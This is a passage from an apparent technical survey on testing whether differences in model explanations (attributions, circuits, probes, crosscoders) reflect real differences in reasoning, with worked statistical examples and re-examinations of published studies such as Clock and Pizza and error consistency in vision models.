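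Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect differences like this. It starts from a kernel k, a function that scores how similar two explanations are, for instance from 0 for very different ones to 1 for identical ones. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the standard estimate, which in simplified notation is

MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b).

Here a and a′ are different explanations from A, and b and b′ are different explanations from B. The result is positive if explanations resemble others from their own group more than those from the other group. With a suitable kernel, which *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) calls characteristic, the true value is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

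A closely related version uses distances instead of similarities. *Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2021) writes it as twice the average distance between groups minus the average distance within each group. For the six credit models, this is 2 × 0.0567 − 0.0533 − 0.0533, or about 0.007, which is exactly twice T. The permutation test on distances is therefore already a test of this kind, and its p-value has the same limits.

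What counts as one observation depends on whether the claim is about two training recipes or two models. For a claim about recipes, each run should contribute one vector, such as its average attribution for every feature. An MMD test on 1,000 explanations from one run of each recipe can produce a tiny p-value, but it supports only a claim about those two models. Since both models explained the same inputs, the permutation should swap their explanations within each input instead of shuffling all 2,000 together.

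MMD gives one number for the whole explanation, so it doesn't show which variables differ. *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (2025) uses Shapley values to divide the discrepancy among the variables. In a test with 20 variables, the ten whose distributions differed between the two groups received positive values, and the ten with matching distributions received negative ones. These values suggest which variables to examine, but they are not significance tests.

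### Testing many features

A researcher who tests 20 features separately at the 0.05 level should expect one false positive if the recipes are the same. One solution is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the features reported as different. *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2020) does this when testing which features matter to a single model's prediction, and the same correction works for differences between recipes.

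The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most kα/m. It then reports the features with the k smallest p-values. Suppose the credit models have 20 features, the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.012, and the rest are above 0.05. With α = 0.05, the first four thresholds are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.010, so the procedure reports three features. Without a correction, the researcher would report four.

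The procedure's guarantee holds for independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence. Attributions may not meet this condition, because a higher score for one feature can mean a lower score for another correlated with it. Burns and colleagues mention the stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which is valid under any dependence. With 20 features it divides each threshold by about 3.6, and in this example no differences would be significant. Summing the scores within groups of correlated features before testing reduces the dependence and the number of tests.

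Corrections also raise the number of runs a permutation test needs. With five runs per recipe, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.008. Benjamini–Hochberg could then report a difference among 20 features only if at least four of them reached that minimum. *Probe with Participation Trophies* uses Holm's correction, which limits the chance of even one false positive. Its largest family contains 150 tests of whether a score tends to rise or fall across seeds. For any result in a family that size to be significant, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/150, or 0.00033. This requires at least 13 seeds, with the score changing in the same direction in all of them.

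### Showing that two recipes are alike

A claim that two recipes lead to the same reasoning needs an equivalence test. Researchers first set a margin, the largest difference too small to matter. They then test two null hypotheses, one that the true difference is above the margin and one that it is below minus the margin. If the test rejects both at the 0.05 level, the recipes are equivalent within that margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies between minus the margin and the margin.

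Suppose the credit researcher chose a margin of 0.05 in advance and then found a difference of only 0.01.

| Runs per recipe | 90% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Five | −0.038 to 0.058 | Undecided |
| Ten | −0.021 to 0.041 | Equivalent within 0.05 |

Neither difference is significant, but only the ten-run study supports a claim of equivalence. If the recipes were identical, the researcher would need about 12 runs of each for an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence within 0.05. Halving the margin would roughly quadruple the number of runs needed.

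The margin should reflect how the claim will be used. A bank might ask how large a change in income's attribution would alter the reasons it gives to applicants. If there is no practical standard, the researcher can set the margin as a fraction of the seed-to-seed spread, but should say so, because a training recipe with noisy runs will get a wide margin. The Multi-Bootstrap (Sellam et al.) can also test against a margin, because it allows thresholds other than zero.

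To claim that two recipes rely equally on all 20 features, a researcher has to show equivalence for each one. The researcher doesn't have to correct for multiple tests, because a single failure blocks the claim. Even then, the claim covers only the features and the distance that the researcher chose.

### When there is only one model on each side

Researchers who compare two commercial language models usually have one trained model from each developer, but they can still make a claim about those two models. In the credit example, the z of 5.6 is the right result for the claim that these two models differ in how much they rely on income for applicants like those in the sample. Riezler and Hagmann describe a permutation test for this situation. For each input, the test swaps the two systems' outputs with probability one half. It then recalculates the difference and repeats the process. The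 same test works for attributions.

A difference between two models does not establish a difference between their training recipes, even if each model has many fine-tuned versions. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 pronoun classifiers on each of two BERT models that had the same recipe but different pretraining seeds. The bias correlation was 0.368 for one and 0.571 for the other, with a p-value of 0.009. If the two models had come from different recipes, this difference would have looked like good evidence that the recipe affects bias.

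A researcher can, however, calculate how small the variation between runs would have to be for the recipe claim to hold. With a difference of 0.05 and 1,000 inputs, z reaches 1.96 only if the standard deviation between runs is below about 0.017. The claim is not credible if smaller models trained in a similar way have a standard deviation of 0.04. It is plausible if theirs is 0.005, though this assumes that large and small models vary to the same degree.

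Sometimes one model has many training runs and the other has only one. Sellam and colleagues compared their 25 models with the single original BERT model. Their models scored higher on a reading test, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.9 to 2.9 percentage points. This interval treats the original as fixed, so it applies only to that model and not to others its developers might have trained. Sellam and colleagues recommend reporting where the single model falls within the distribution of the others and interpreting the result conservatively.

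When a permutation test compares a single model with S runs on the other side, the p-value is 1/(S + 1) if the single model's explanation is the most unusual of all, so reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 runs. Adding runs on only one side has limited value, because the single model's deviation from its recipe's average stays the same however many runs are added. In the credit example, even an unlimited number of A runs would raise z only from 0.87 to 1.23.

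## When a difference in explanations is a difference in reasoning

A significant difference that reappears in new training runs shows that two training recipes produce different explanations. To conclude that they also produce different reasoning, a researcher must assume that the explanations describe what the networks compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways explanations can go wrong.

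### The four failures

An explanation can serve as a simpler model that answers questions about the network, such as what the output would be with a certain unit switched off. In simplified notation, the error of an explanation e is

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

where D measures how far apart the two answers are.

Estimation error occurs when limited data, a random seed or an approximation causes the method to return an explanation other than the one with the lowest error. A test across training runs accounts for the random part of estimation error but can't detect systematic errors, such as a gradient approximation misranking the same edges in every run of one training recipe.

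Poor fit means that even the best available explanation has a large error. Suppose a weighted sum of the input features accounts for 95 percent of the variance in model A's outputs but only 40 percent in model B's. Comparing the weights would then mean comparing a good summary of A with a bad summary of B. Reporting the error for both models would reveal the problem.

Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations share the lowest error, so the evidence can't choose between them.

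The last failure is a mismatch between the measurement and the claim, such as assuming that a model uses whatever information a probe can decode from it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a copy of a language model with one extra neuron, which records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections. The copy gives the same output as the original on every input, even if a probe can read gender more easily from the copy.

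More data and more training runs reduce random estimation error, but they don't fix poor fit, non-identifiability or a mismatched claim.

### Two pathways in one network

*The Dead Salmons* gives a minimal example of non-identifiability. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. The output therefore always equals X, and either unit alone would be enough to produce it.

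To test a circuit, the researcher sets every unit outside it to zero and checks whether the output is still right. Setting a unit to a value has no effect on a circuit that doesn't include it.

| Circuit | Matches the network on normal inputs | Output when X = 0 and A is forced to 1 | Output when X = 0 and B is forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | Always | 1 | 0 |
| B only | Always | 0 | 1 |
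| A and B | Always | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | Only when X = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full network | – | 1 | 1 |

If two researchers look for the smallest circuit, one could find A and the other B. Neither has made a mistake, even though their circuits have a Jaccard index of zero. Unlimited data on normal inputs would not distinguish the two circuits, and neither would a preference for simpler ones, because both have one unit. Swapping the names A and B leaves the network unchanged, so any rule that treats the units alike must give them the same score.

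Non-identifiability can even produce a difference in explanations that replicates perfectly. Suppose two recipes both produce this network, but A's activation is slightly larger in every run of one recipe and B's is slightly larger in every run of the other. If the search method breaks ties by activation size, it always returns A for one recipe and B for the other. With ten runs per recipe, the permutation test gives its smallest possible p-value, 0.00001, even though either unit suffices in every network.

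### Underspecification and overdetermination

The two-pathway network is an example of overdetermination, in which several causes are each sufficient for the same result. Overdetermination mainly affects methods that intervene on a network. Switching off either A or B alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tests one unit at a time might conclude that neither matters.

The remedy is to ask more questions, such as what the circuit outputs when the researcher forces A or B to 1. In the table, only the circuit with both units gets this right. *The Dead Salmons* shows that if some explanation answers every question perfectly, adding questions can shrink the set of perfect explanations but never enlarge it. In a large network, it is hard to know which interventions will separate the pathways, especially if some pathways operate only in certain contexts.

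Underspecification means that many predictive models fit the same data equally well. It mainly affects probes, attributions and sparse features. Suppose two activations are equal on every sentence in a data set, and either one predicts whether the subject is plural. A linear probe could give them weights of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0.5 and 0.5, and make the same predictions each time. Probes trained on two models with such activations could look entirely different by chance.

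The remedy here is to restrict the explanations, for example by limiting a probe's capacity or penalising large weights. A penalty on squared weights would favour 0.5 and 0.5, because 0.5² + 0.5² is 0.5, while 1² + 0² is 1. A penalty on absolute weights would not separate the three options, since the absolute weights add up to 1 in each. A restriction makes the two probes comparable, but it doesn't show which activation either model uses.

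If several explanations remain, *The Dead Salmons* recommends reporting all of them. Researchers can then compare two models by their sets of explanations. If the circuit "A only" fits both models perfectly, a search that returns it for just one of them is no evidence that they reason differently.

### Counting the explanations

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) measured how common non-identifiability is in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can build XOR from simpler logic gates in more than one way. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1, or check separately for each of the two cases in which only one input is 1.

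The researchers ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates and found an average of 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in all. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

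No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Going from two to five neurons per hidden layer raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing.

These counts overstate the disagreement about reasoning. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. Many of the circuits probably also overlap, because adding a harmless neuron to a working circuit can produce another working circuit. But the XOR network matched two different algorithms perfectly, so there was also ambiguity about which algorithm it used.

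Studies of real language models suggest that the ambiguity persists, though large models might have less of it, since the number of explanations fell as the small networks learned more tasks, at least up to four. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for a circuit that could complete sentences with the right name, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same edges. Both circuits chose the right name every time. They had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1 percent. Random circuits of these sizes would share about 46.

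But the two circuits are not simply spare copies of each other. When the researchers removed one circuit's edges from the full model, accuracy fell to about 46 percent, slightly below chance for a choice between two names, even though the other circuit still had more than 90 percent of its edges. Either the 96 shared edges are crucial, or edges outside both circuits interfere with what remains. The search also rewarded circuits whose removal damaged performance, so it may have assembled subnetworks that can do the task but do not reflect how the full model normally does it.

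Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found smaller-scale redundancy in three language models. For each of several two-step questions, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets. Replacing the neurons' activations with those from only the first step could change the model's preferred answer, for instance from "Scar" to "Simba" in a question about *The Lion King*. Replacing all 12 changed the answer to 10 questions in one model, 10 in another and 8 in the third. For 3, 7 and 7 of these questions, respectively, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

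Unstable circuits do not prove non-identifiability, because some of the instability may come from finite samples or approximation error, as Méloux and colleagues note in their work on circuit variance. Increasing the sample helps to distinguish estimation error from non-identifiability. If the circuits converge as the sample grows, the problem was estimation error, but if they keep differing while each fits equally well, non-identifiability is more likely.

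### Finding an algorithm in a random network

Researchers who start with an algorithm often use a framework called causal abstraction, which tests whether a network responds to interventions as the algorithm would. For the task with names, the algorithm might have one intermediate variable, which records whether the person giving something was named first or second. The test has four steps:

1. Learn an alignment map, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which should hold the variable.
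2. Run the network on two sentences and replace those coordinates in one with their values from the other.
3. Reverse the map and let the network finish its calculation.
4. Check whether the output is what the algorithm would give with the variable replaced in the same way.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of correct outputs. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under fairly weak assumptions, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it if the map can be any reversible function. The main assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input and that every layer can still produce every output.

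The experiments also cover networks that fail at the task, which the proof does not. With a flexible map, language models with random weights reached nearly 100 percent on the task with names. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only for the fully trained model. A flexible map can evidently perform much of the computation itself, so finding the same algorithm in two models with one is no evidence that they reason alike.

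Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the proof but not the conclusion that causal abstraction is empty. They grant that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense whenever some map exists, but argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new situations. For example, if a child who compares pairs of shapes and faces has learned a general rule about sameness, they should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. A contrived map is unlikely to support predictions like this.

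An experiment by Sutter, Minder and colleagues supports the reply. Their maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on sentences with names absent from training. An ordinary held-out test set is therefore too easy, and the test inputs need to differ from the training inputs in a way that shouldn't matter to the algorithm.

Restricting the map to linear functions is another common defence, but *Parasite Features* shows that it isn't always enough. Suppose the inert gender neuron in the earlier language model is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. Another activation controls the verb and is −0.5 for singular subjects and 0.5 for plural ones. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees creates a coordinate that mixes the two equally. Copying this coordinate's value from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter" raises both activations by 1. The activation that controls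 the verb goes from −0.5 to 0.5, so the verb changes from "is" to "are". The test seems to show that gender controls whether the verb is plural, although the model never uses gender that way.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such spurious features in real language models performing grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that passing an intervention test is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be faithful.

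### Equally accurate models

Two models can also have different weights and identical outputs. Many networks use units that output their total input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling such a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights changes the unit's activation but not the network's output. Comparing raw weights or activations would therefore show a difference unrelated to reasoning.

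Exact SHAP scores avoid this problem because they depend only on a model's outputs and the background data. If two models have different exact scores with the same background data, they must give different outputs on some inputs, though perhaps only on the unrealistic ones that SHAP creates. Matching scores don't show whether the models compute their outputs the same way, since quicksort and mergesort would have identical scores just because they return the same outputs.

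Models that are equally accurate usually don't have identical outputs. Thackshanaramana compared models that assigned the same labels, but two models can both label a defendant high-risk when one predicts a 51 percent risk and the other 99 percent. In 35.4 percent of the comparisons, the rank correlation between the models' attributions was below 0.5. In one case, a tree model and a logistic regression both rated a defendant high-risk, but the largest attribution was to prior convictions in the tree model and to age in the logistic regression. Both explanations can be correct, because the models differ.

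Statisticians call the set of models whose error is within a small margin of the best the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. In 2019, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed measuring how much a feature's importance varies across this set. They define a model's reliance on a feature as

reliance = error after shuffling the feature's values among the inputs / ordinary error,

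and report the lowest and highest reliance among the nearly optimal models.

Suppose income and savings rise and fall together in a set of loan applications. Model A uses only income, model B uses only savings, and each is wrong about 10 percent of applicants. Shuffling income among the applicants raises A's error to 30 percent and leaves B's at 10 percent. Reliance on income is the error after shuffling divided by the error before, so it is 3 for A and 1 for B. If these are the highest and lowest values among accurate models of this type, the range is 1 to 3. Because the range includes 1, a model can be accurate without using income. A range of 2 to 3 would mean that every accurate model of this type relies on income, which would be a finding about the data.

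The difference between A and B is real, since they will make different predictions for an applicant with a high income and no savings. But the data allow either model, so the difference is not a property of the data. It may not be a property of the training recipe either, because the same recipe with another seed could have produced a model that uses the other feature. The range is not enough to settle a claim about recipes, since training may never produce some of the models in the set.

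Thackshanaramana cites two later extensions of the idea. Marx and colleagues (2020) measured how often nearly optimal models make conflicting predictions, and Laberge and colleagues (2023) combined such models' conflicting feature rankings into a partial order. A partial order can leave two features unranked when the models disagree about their order, so it suits claims about the data better than one model's ranking does.

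### Checking with a second method

Suppose a researcher has used SHAP to conclude that model A relies on income and model B on savings. A second method is a useful check if it makes different assumptions. Two methods that rely on the same gradients or the same baseline could agree because they share an error. To avoid SHAP's unrealistic combinations of features, the researcher could swap savings only between applicants with similar incomes and measure how much each model's decisions change.

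The claim fails this check if the second method gives the opposite pattern, or if an equivalence test shows that any difference is too small to matter. A result can also fall between passing and failing. When Thackshanaramana replaced SHAP with LIME, tree models still agreed more with each other than with linear ones, but most of the gap disappeared.

A researcher can test whether two circuits with little structural overlap do the same job. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which studied how circuits change when the analysis is varied in reasonable ways, ran such a test and found that its circuits were not interchangeable. If they had been, the structural difference would have been weak evidence of a difference in computation.

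### Predicting where the models will diverge

A correct claim about how two models reason differently should predict where they will disagree. To test the claim that A gives more weight to income and B to savings, the researcher could select, before looking at any outputs, some applicants with high incomes and low savings and others with low incomes and high savings. If the claim is right, A should favour the first group and B the second. If both models favour the same group by similar amounts, the claim is wrong, at least for applicants like these.

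The best inputs for this check are unusual but realistic. Ordinary applicants are not very useful because their income and savings usually favour the same decision, while absurd ones may make both models behave erratically. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that locating an algorithm's variables with linear maps can help predict a language model's behaviour on variants of a task. In one example, the task is to decide whether a price falls between two numbers, and the variant changes the currency from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

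Predictions about outputs can't test every claim. If two models use different algorithms that always give the same answer, the researcher has to examine the models' internal computations to tell the algorithms apart.

### Intervening on both models

A causal check requires an intervention that should affect one model and not the other. Suppose a one-pathway network has A and B both copy the input, but only A feeds into the output. It has the same outputs as the two-pathway network, a probe can read the input from B in both, and the circuit "A only" reproduces the outputs of both perfectly. But forcing B to 1 when the input is 0 changes only the two-pathway network's output. Changing both outputs or neither would have refuted the claim that only one network uses B.

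In larger models, the researcher should test the difference between the two effects directly instead of comparing separate p-values, and use an equivalence test before saying that the intervention doesn't affect one of the models.

The type of intervention matters too, because setting neurons to zero can show that a model needs them without showing that they hold information about the answer. In one experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero while a small Qwen3 model answered questions about capital cities. This reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27 percent, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the original 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because the activations hardly varied from question to question. The model needed a roughly constant signal from these neurons, and there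 was no sign that they carried information specific to individual answers such as Paris or Stockholm.

If setting neurons to zero damages one model more than another, the researcher should repeat the comparison using activations from other inputs instead of zeros. When the intervention uses a learned map, it also helps to search for a feature that neither model should have, such as the subject's gender controlling the verb's number. If the method finds that feature, its other findings are not convincing.

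A successful intervention may still show only a difference of degree. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that a model can run several algorithms for the same task at once. If disabling one pathway changes 70 percent of model A's answers and 30 percent of model B's, both models use that pathway, and the evidence supports the claim that they rely on it to different degrees, not that they use different algorithms.

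## Published comparisons that have been re-examined

Researchers have re-examined only a few published comparisons of how models reason, and they tend to pick ones they already doubt. The cases below therefore can't show what share of comparisons would survive re-examination. They are more useful for showing what kinds of error researchers can find this way.

### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a small change to a network's architecture can change the algorithm it learns. They trained small transformers on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, so that 10 + 3 = 1, but they used 59 numbers instead of 12. The architectures differed in attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different inputs. Model A gave the two numbers fixed, equal weights, while Model B had ordinary attention,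 in which the weights depend on the inputs. Both models learned the task perfectly.

Both models represented each number as a point on a circle. On a 12-hour dial, each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. To add 10 and 3, the Clock algorithm adds their angles to get 390 degrees, which is one full turn plus 30 degrees, the position of 1. Because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, a network that adds angles using the points' coordinates has to multiply, which attention makes possible.

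The Pizza algorithm finds the midpoint between the two points, which requires no multiplication. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. These three pairs all add up to 1:

| Pair | Clock: total angle after full turns | Pizza: direction of midpoint | Pizza: midpoint's distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 7 | 30° | 195° | 0.97 |
| 8 and 5 | 30° | 195° | 0.71 |
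| 10 and 3 | 30° | 15° | 0.26 |

The directions 15° and 195° are opposite ends of the same line, and doubling either angle gives 30°, the position of 1. A network can approximate the doubling with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

Pizza works badly for numbers on opposite sides of the dial. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Networks compensate by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders. Model A got 32.8 percent of sums right when Zhong and colleagues left it with only one circle, and 91.4 percent when they left it with three.

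The two algorithms give each possible answer c a different score:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)),

where w is the angle between consecutive numbers. The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, so a Pizza network's score for the right answer depends on how far apart a and b are.

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the algorithms apart. One of them, gradient symmetricity, compares how the output responds to small changes in the first number's point and in the second's. It is the average cosine similarity between the two gradients. In Pizza, only the sum of the two points matters, so the same change to either point has the same effect and the similarity is 1. In Clock, the effect of changing one point depends on where the other is, so the similarity is lower.

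Distance irrelevance is the average standard deviation of the correct answers' scores among pairs with the same gap, a − b, divided by the standard deviation of those scores over all pairs. A value near 0 means that the gap largely determines the score, as in Pizza.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

In addition to the two networks, Zhong and colleagues trained many others with intermediate strengths of attention. They found a fairly sharp change from Pizza to Clock as attention became stronger. That analysis covered only networks with circular representations, about a third of their one-layer networks.

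### The same disc in both networks

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, examined a Pizza network and a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and reached a different conclusion. They looked at the layer of neurons just after attention, where the two algorithms should differ. In each network, two directions accounted for more than 99 percent of the variance in the inputs to a group of neurons tuned to the same circle.

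That number alone can't distinguish the algorithms, because the rim of a circle and a filled disc are both flat, but the shape of the points can. Clock would put every pair with the same sum at one point on the rim, leaving the middle empty. In both networks, the points filled a disc, as Pizza's midpoints would.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues explain the disc using earlier evidence that each first-layer neuron receives an input of roughly

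cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where the phases φ and ψ determine which values of a and b activate the neuron most. If φ equals ψ in every neuron, all the inputs are combinations of just two quantities, cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. These are twice the midpoint's coordinates, so the result is a disc. If the phases differ, the inputs depend on four quantities and form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither case produces Clock's rim, because the formula never multiplies a term in a by a term in b. The proof therefore rules out Clock only as far as the formula describes real neurons.

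They also trained hundreds of new networks, using both kinds of attention and two simpler designs without attention. MLP-Add adds the two numbers' representations, and MLP-Concat places them side by side. The main text describes 703 networks in total, but an appendix describes 703 of each design.

In a separate analysis of 100 training runs per design and depth, the researchers classified the shapes by counting holes, with none for a disc and one for a ring. Both attention designs mostly produced discs in the first layer, and MLP-Concat produced a torus. However, the method has trouble finding small holes. The researchers checked some of the discs it reported in the output layer and found that they were rings. The same error in the first layer would make Clock look like Pizza. This error can't explain the two original networks, whose plots show points near the centre.

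### Small differences are not equivalence

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues say that the attention designs learn the same algorithm, but they found differences in their own tests. For every neuron, they recorded the pair of numbers that activated it most, which shows how closely its phases match. They then compared the designs on these pairs, and on the two measures from the 2023 study, using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is zero for identical distributions.

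| Designs compared | Neurons' preferred pairs | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.034 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
| Constant attention and MLP-Add | 0.097 | 1.273 | 0.753 |
| Ordinary attention and MLP-Add | 0.124 | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| MLP-Add and MLP-Concat | 0.289 | 1.347 | 1.249 |

All these differences are statistically significant. A second method, which located each neuron's preferred pair by its average position, gave a distance of 0.021 between the attention designs (p = 0.008). The researchers never set an equivalence margin, so the study didn't show equivalence.

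How similar the designs look depends on the measure. The two attention designs are 12 percent as far apart as MLP-Add and MLP-Concat when measured by the neurons' preferred pairs, and 58 percent as far apart when measured by gradient symmetricity. The gradient symmetricity comparison also uses the right unit of replication, since each trained network contributes one data point. The test of preferred pairs drew 20,000 points per design from the pooled neurons, and neurons from the same network are not independent.

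Even the difference in gradient symmetricity may not come from attention, because the networks with ordinary attention had three times the learning rate and 25 times the weight decay of those with constant attention. Individual networks of the two designs also overlapped on both 2023 measures, so neither could reliably identify a network's design.

The first-layer shape may not describe the whole algorithm. MLP-Add has the same disc as the attention networks but scores far from both on the 2023 measures. The main text describes the attention networks' discs as vector addition, but the conclusion in an appendix is that these networks are "far from vector addition". A few neurons in the ordinary-attention networks also respond directly to the sum a + b, which requires the kind of multiplication that Clock uses. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found no such neurons in the other designs.

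The 2025 study makes it hard to argue that one design learns Clock and the other learns Pizza. The evidence better fits a difference of degree, in which ordinary attention adds some multiplication to a mostly Pizza-like first layer. To show that the designs are equivalent, researchers would have to train both with the same settings, choose an equivalence margin, and test whether the difference across networks falls within it.

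### Error consistency in people and vision models

Researchers can also compare models by their mistakes, since two models that get the same images wrong may be using similar strategies. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues proposed error consistency, which measures whether two models' errors overlap more than expected by chance. It is Cohen's kappa applied to whether each answer is right or wrong.

Suppose two models each classify 1,000 images with 75 percent accuracy. Both are right on 650 images and both are wrong on 150, so they agree on 80 percent. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5 percent. Their error consistency is

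(0.80 − 0.625)/(1 − 0.625) = 0.47.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two models are equally accurate, an error consistency score of 0.47 is what would result if the second model copied the first on 47 percent of images and answered independently on the rest.

Error consistency has a ceiling when two models differ in accuracy. Models with accuracies of 95 and 60 percent can agree on at most 65 percent of images, and chance alone would give 59 percent, so their error consistency can't exceed 0.15, however similar their strategies. If one model is always right and the other is not, the score is zero.

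In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues used error consistency to compare 52 vision models with people. The images covered 17 kinds of distortion, and typically four to six people classified each set. People's errors were more consistent with each other's than with the models'. The researchers also scored each model on how human-like its errors were and ranked the models by these scores.

Klein and colleagues, including two of the three researchers who introduced the measure, recalculated the results 10,000 times with resampled trials. The gap between people and models was too large to be sampling noise. Some of it could still come from differences in accuracy, which resampling does not correct for. People's accuracies were closer to each other's than to the models', and this raises the maximum possible score for comparisons between people.

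The ranking of models was less certain, because each model's 95 percent confidence interval overlapped its neighbours'. Klein and colleagues measured the ranking's stability with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Tau averaged 0.88 between the original ranking and the resampled ones, so on average 94 percent of pairs kept their order and 6 percent swapped, or about 80 of the 1,326 pairs among 52 models. (Klein and colleagues describe the 0.88 as an 88 percent chance of agreement, which overlooks the subtraction.) The broad ranking was therefore fairly stable, but the positions of close neighbours were not.

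Two models can differ significantly even if their confidence intervals overlap. Suppose their scores differ by 0.05 and each has a standard error of 0.02. Their 95 percent intervals overlap. But both models saw the same images and were compared with the same people, so their sampling errors may be correlated. If the correlation is 0.8, the standard error of the difference is only 0.013, and the difference is almost four standard errors. Testing the difference directly could therefore distinguish some models whose intervals overlap.

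The same human data contribute to Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks models by how closely they match human brains and behaviour. A vision transformer trained with CLIP, a method that learns from images and their captions, had the highest error consistency. Given the uncertainty in the scores, any of the other nine models in the top ten could have been second. Klein and colleagues did not have these models' individual answers, so they estimated the uncertainty from summary scores. Their assumptions were conservative, so the true intervals may be narrower.

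All these intervals describe particular trained models. Retraining could change a model's place in the ranking, just as gender bias varied across 25 BERT models that differed only in their seed in the MultiBERTs study. The resampling Klein and colleagues describe also covers trials rather than people, and each experiment had so few people that the intervals may be too narrow for a claim about people in general.

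More trials would reduce at least one source of uncertainty. In simulations with a true error consistency of 0.5, the 95 percent interval was about 0.2 wide with 400 trials, roughly as large as the gap between people and models. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per model or person. They also recommend an accuracy of about 75 percent, because scores become unstable when almost all answers are right or almost all are wrong.

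### Crosscoders and features that seem unique

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary of features for two models. Researchers have used crosscoders to study what changes when a developer turns a base model, trained only to continue text, into a chat model. Each feature has one activation, f, shared by both models, and a separate direction in each, d_base and d_chat. The crosscoder reconstructs each model's activations as an ordinary sparse autoencoder would, using that model's directions.

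If a feature's direction in the base model has a length of zero, the feature contributes nothing to the reconstruction of that model. Lindsey and colleagues, who introduced crosscoders in 2024, classified features by the relative lengths of their directions:

Δ = ½[1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖)/max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)].

A score of 1 means only the chat model uses the feature, 0 means only the base model does, and 0.5 means both use it equally. The scores fell into three distinct groups, and the features near 1 looked like concepts the model had learned during chat training.

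*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed that crosscoder training could produce many of the features that look unique to the chat model. The original training loss adds a penalty proportional to f(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖), which keeps most features inactive but can also make a shared feature look unique to the chat model.

One is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1.0 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. Let f be 1 and the penalty be 0.8 times the length of each direction. For a concept of strength s, training chooses a length d that minimises

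(s − d)² + 0.8d.

The best length is s − 0.4, or zero if that is negative, so the chat direction has a length of 0.6 and the base direction a length of zero. The feature gets a Δ of 1, as if the base model lacked the concept, even though the concept is 30 percent as strong there as in the chat model.

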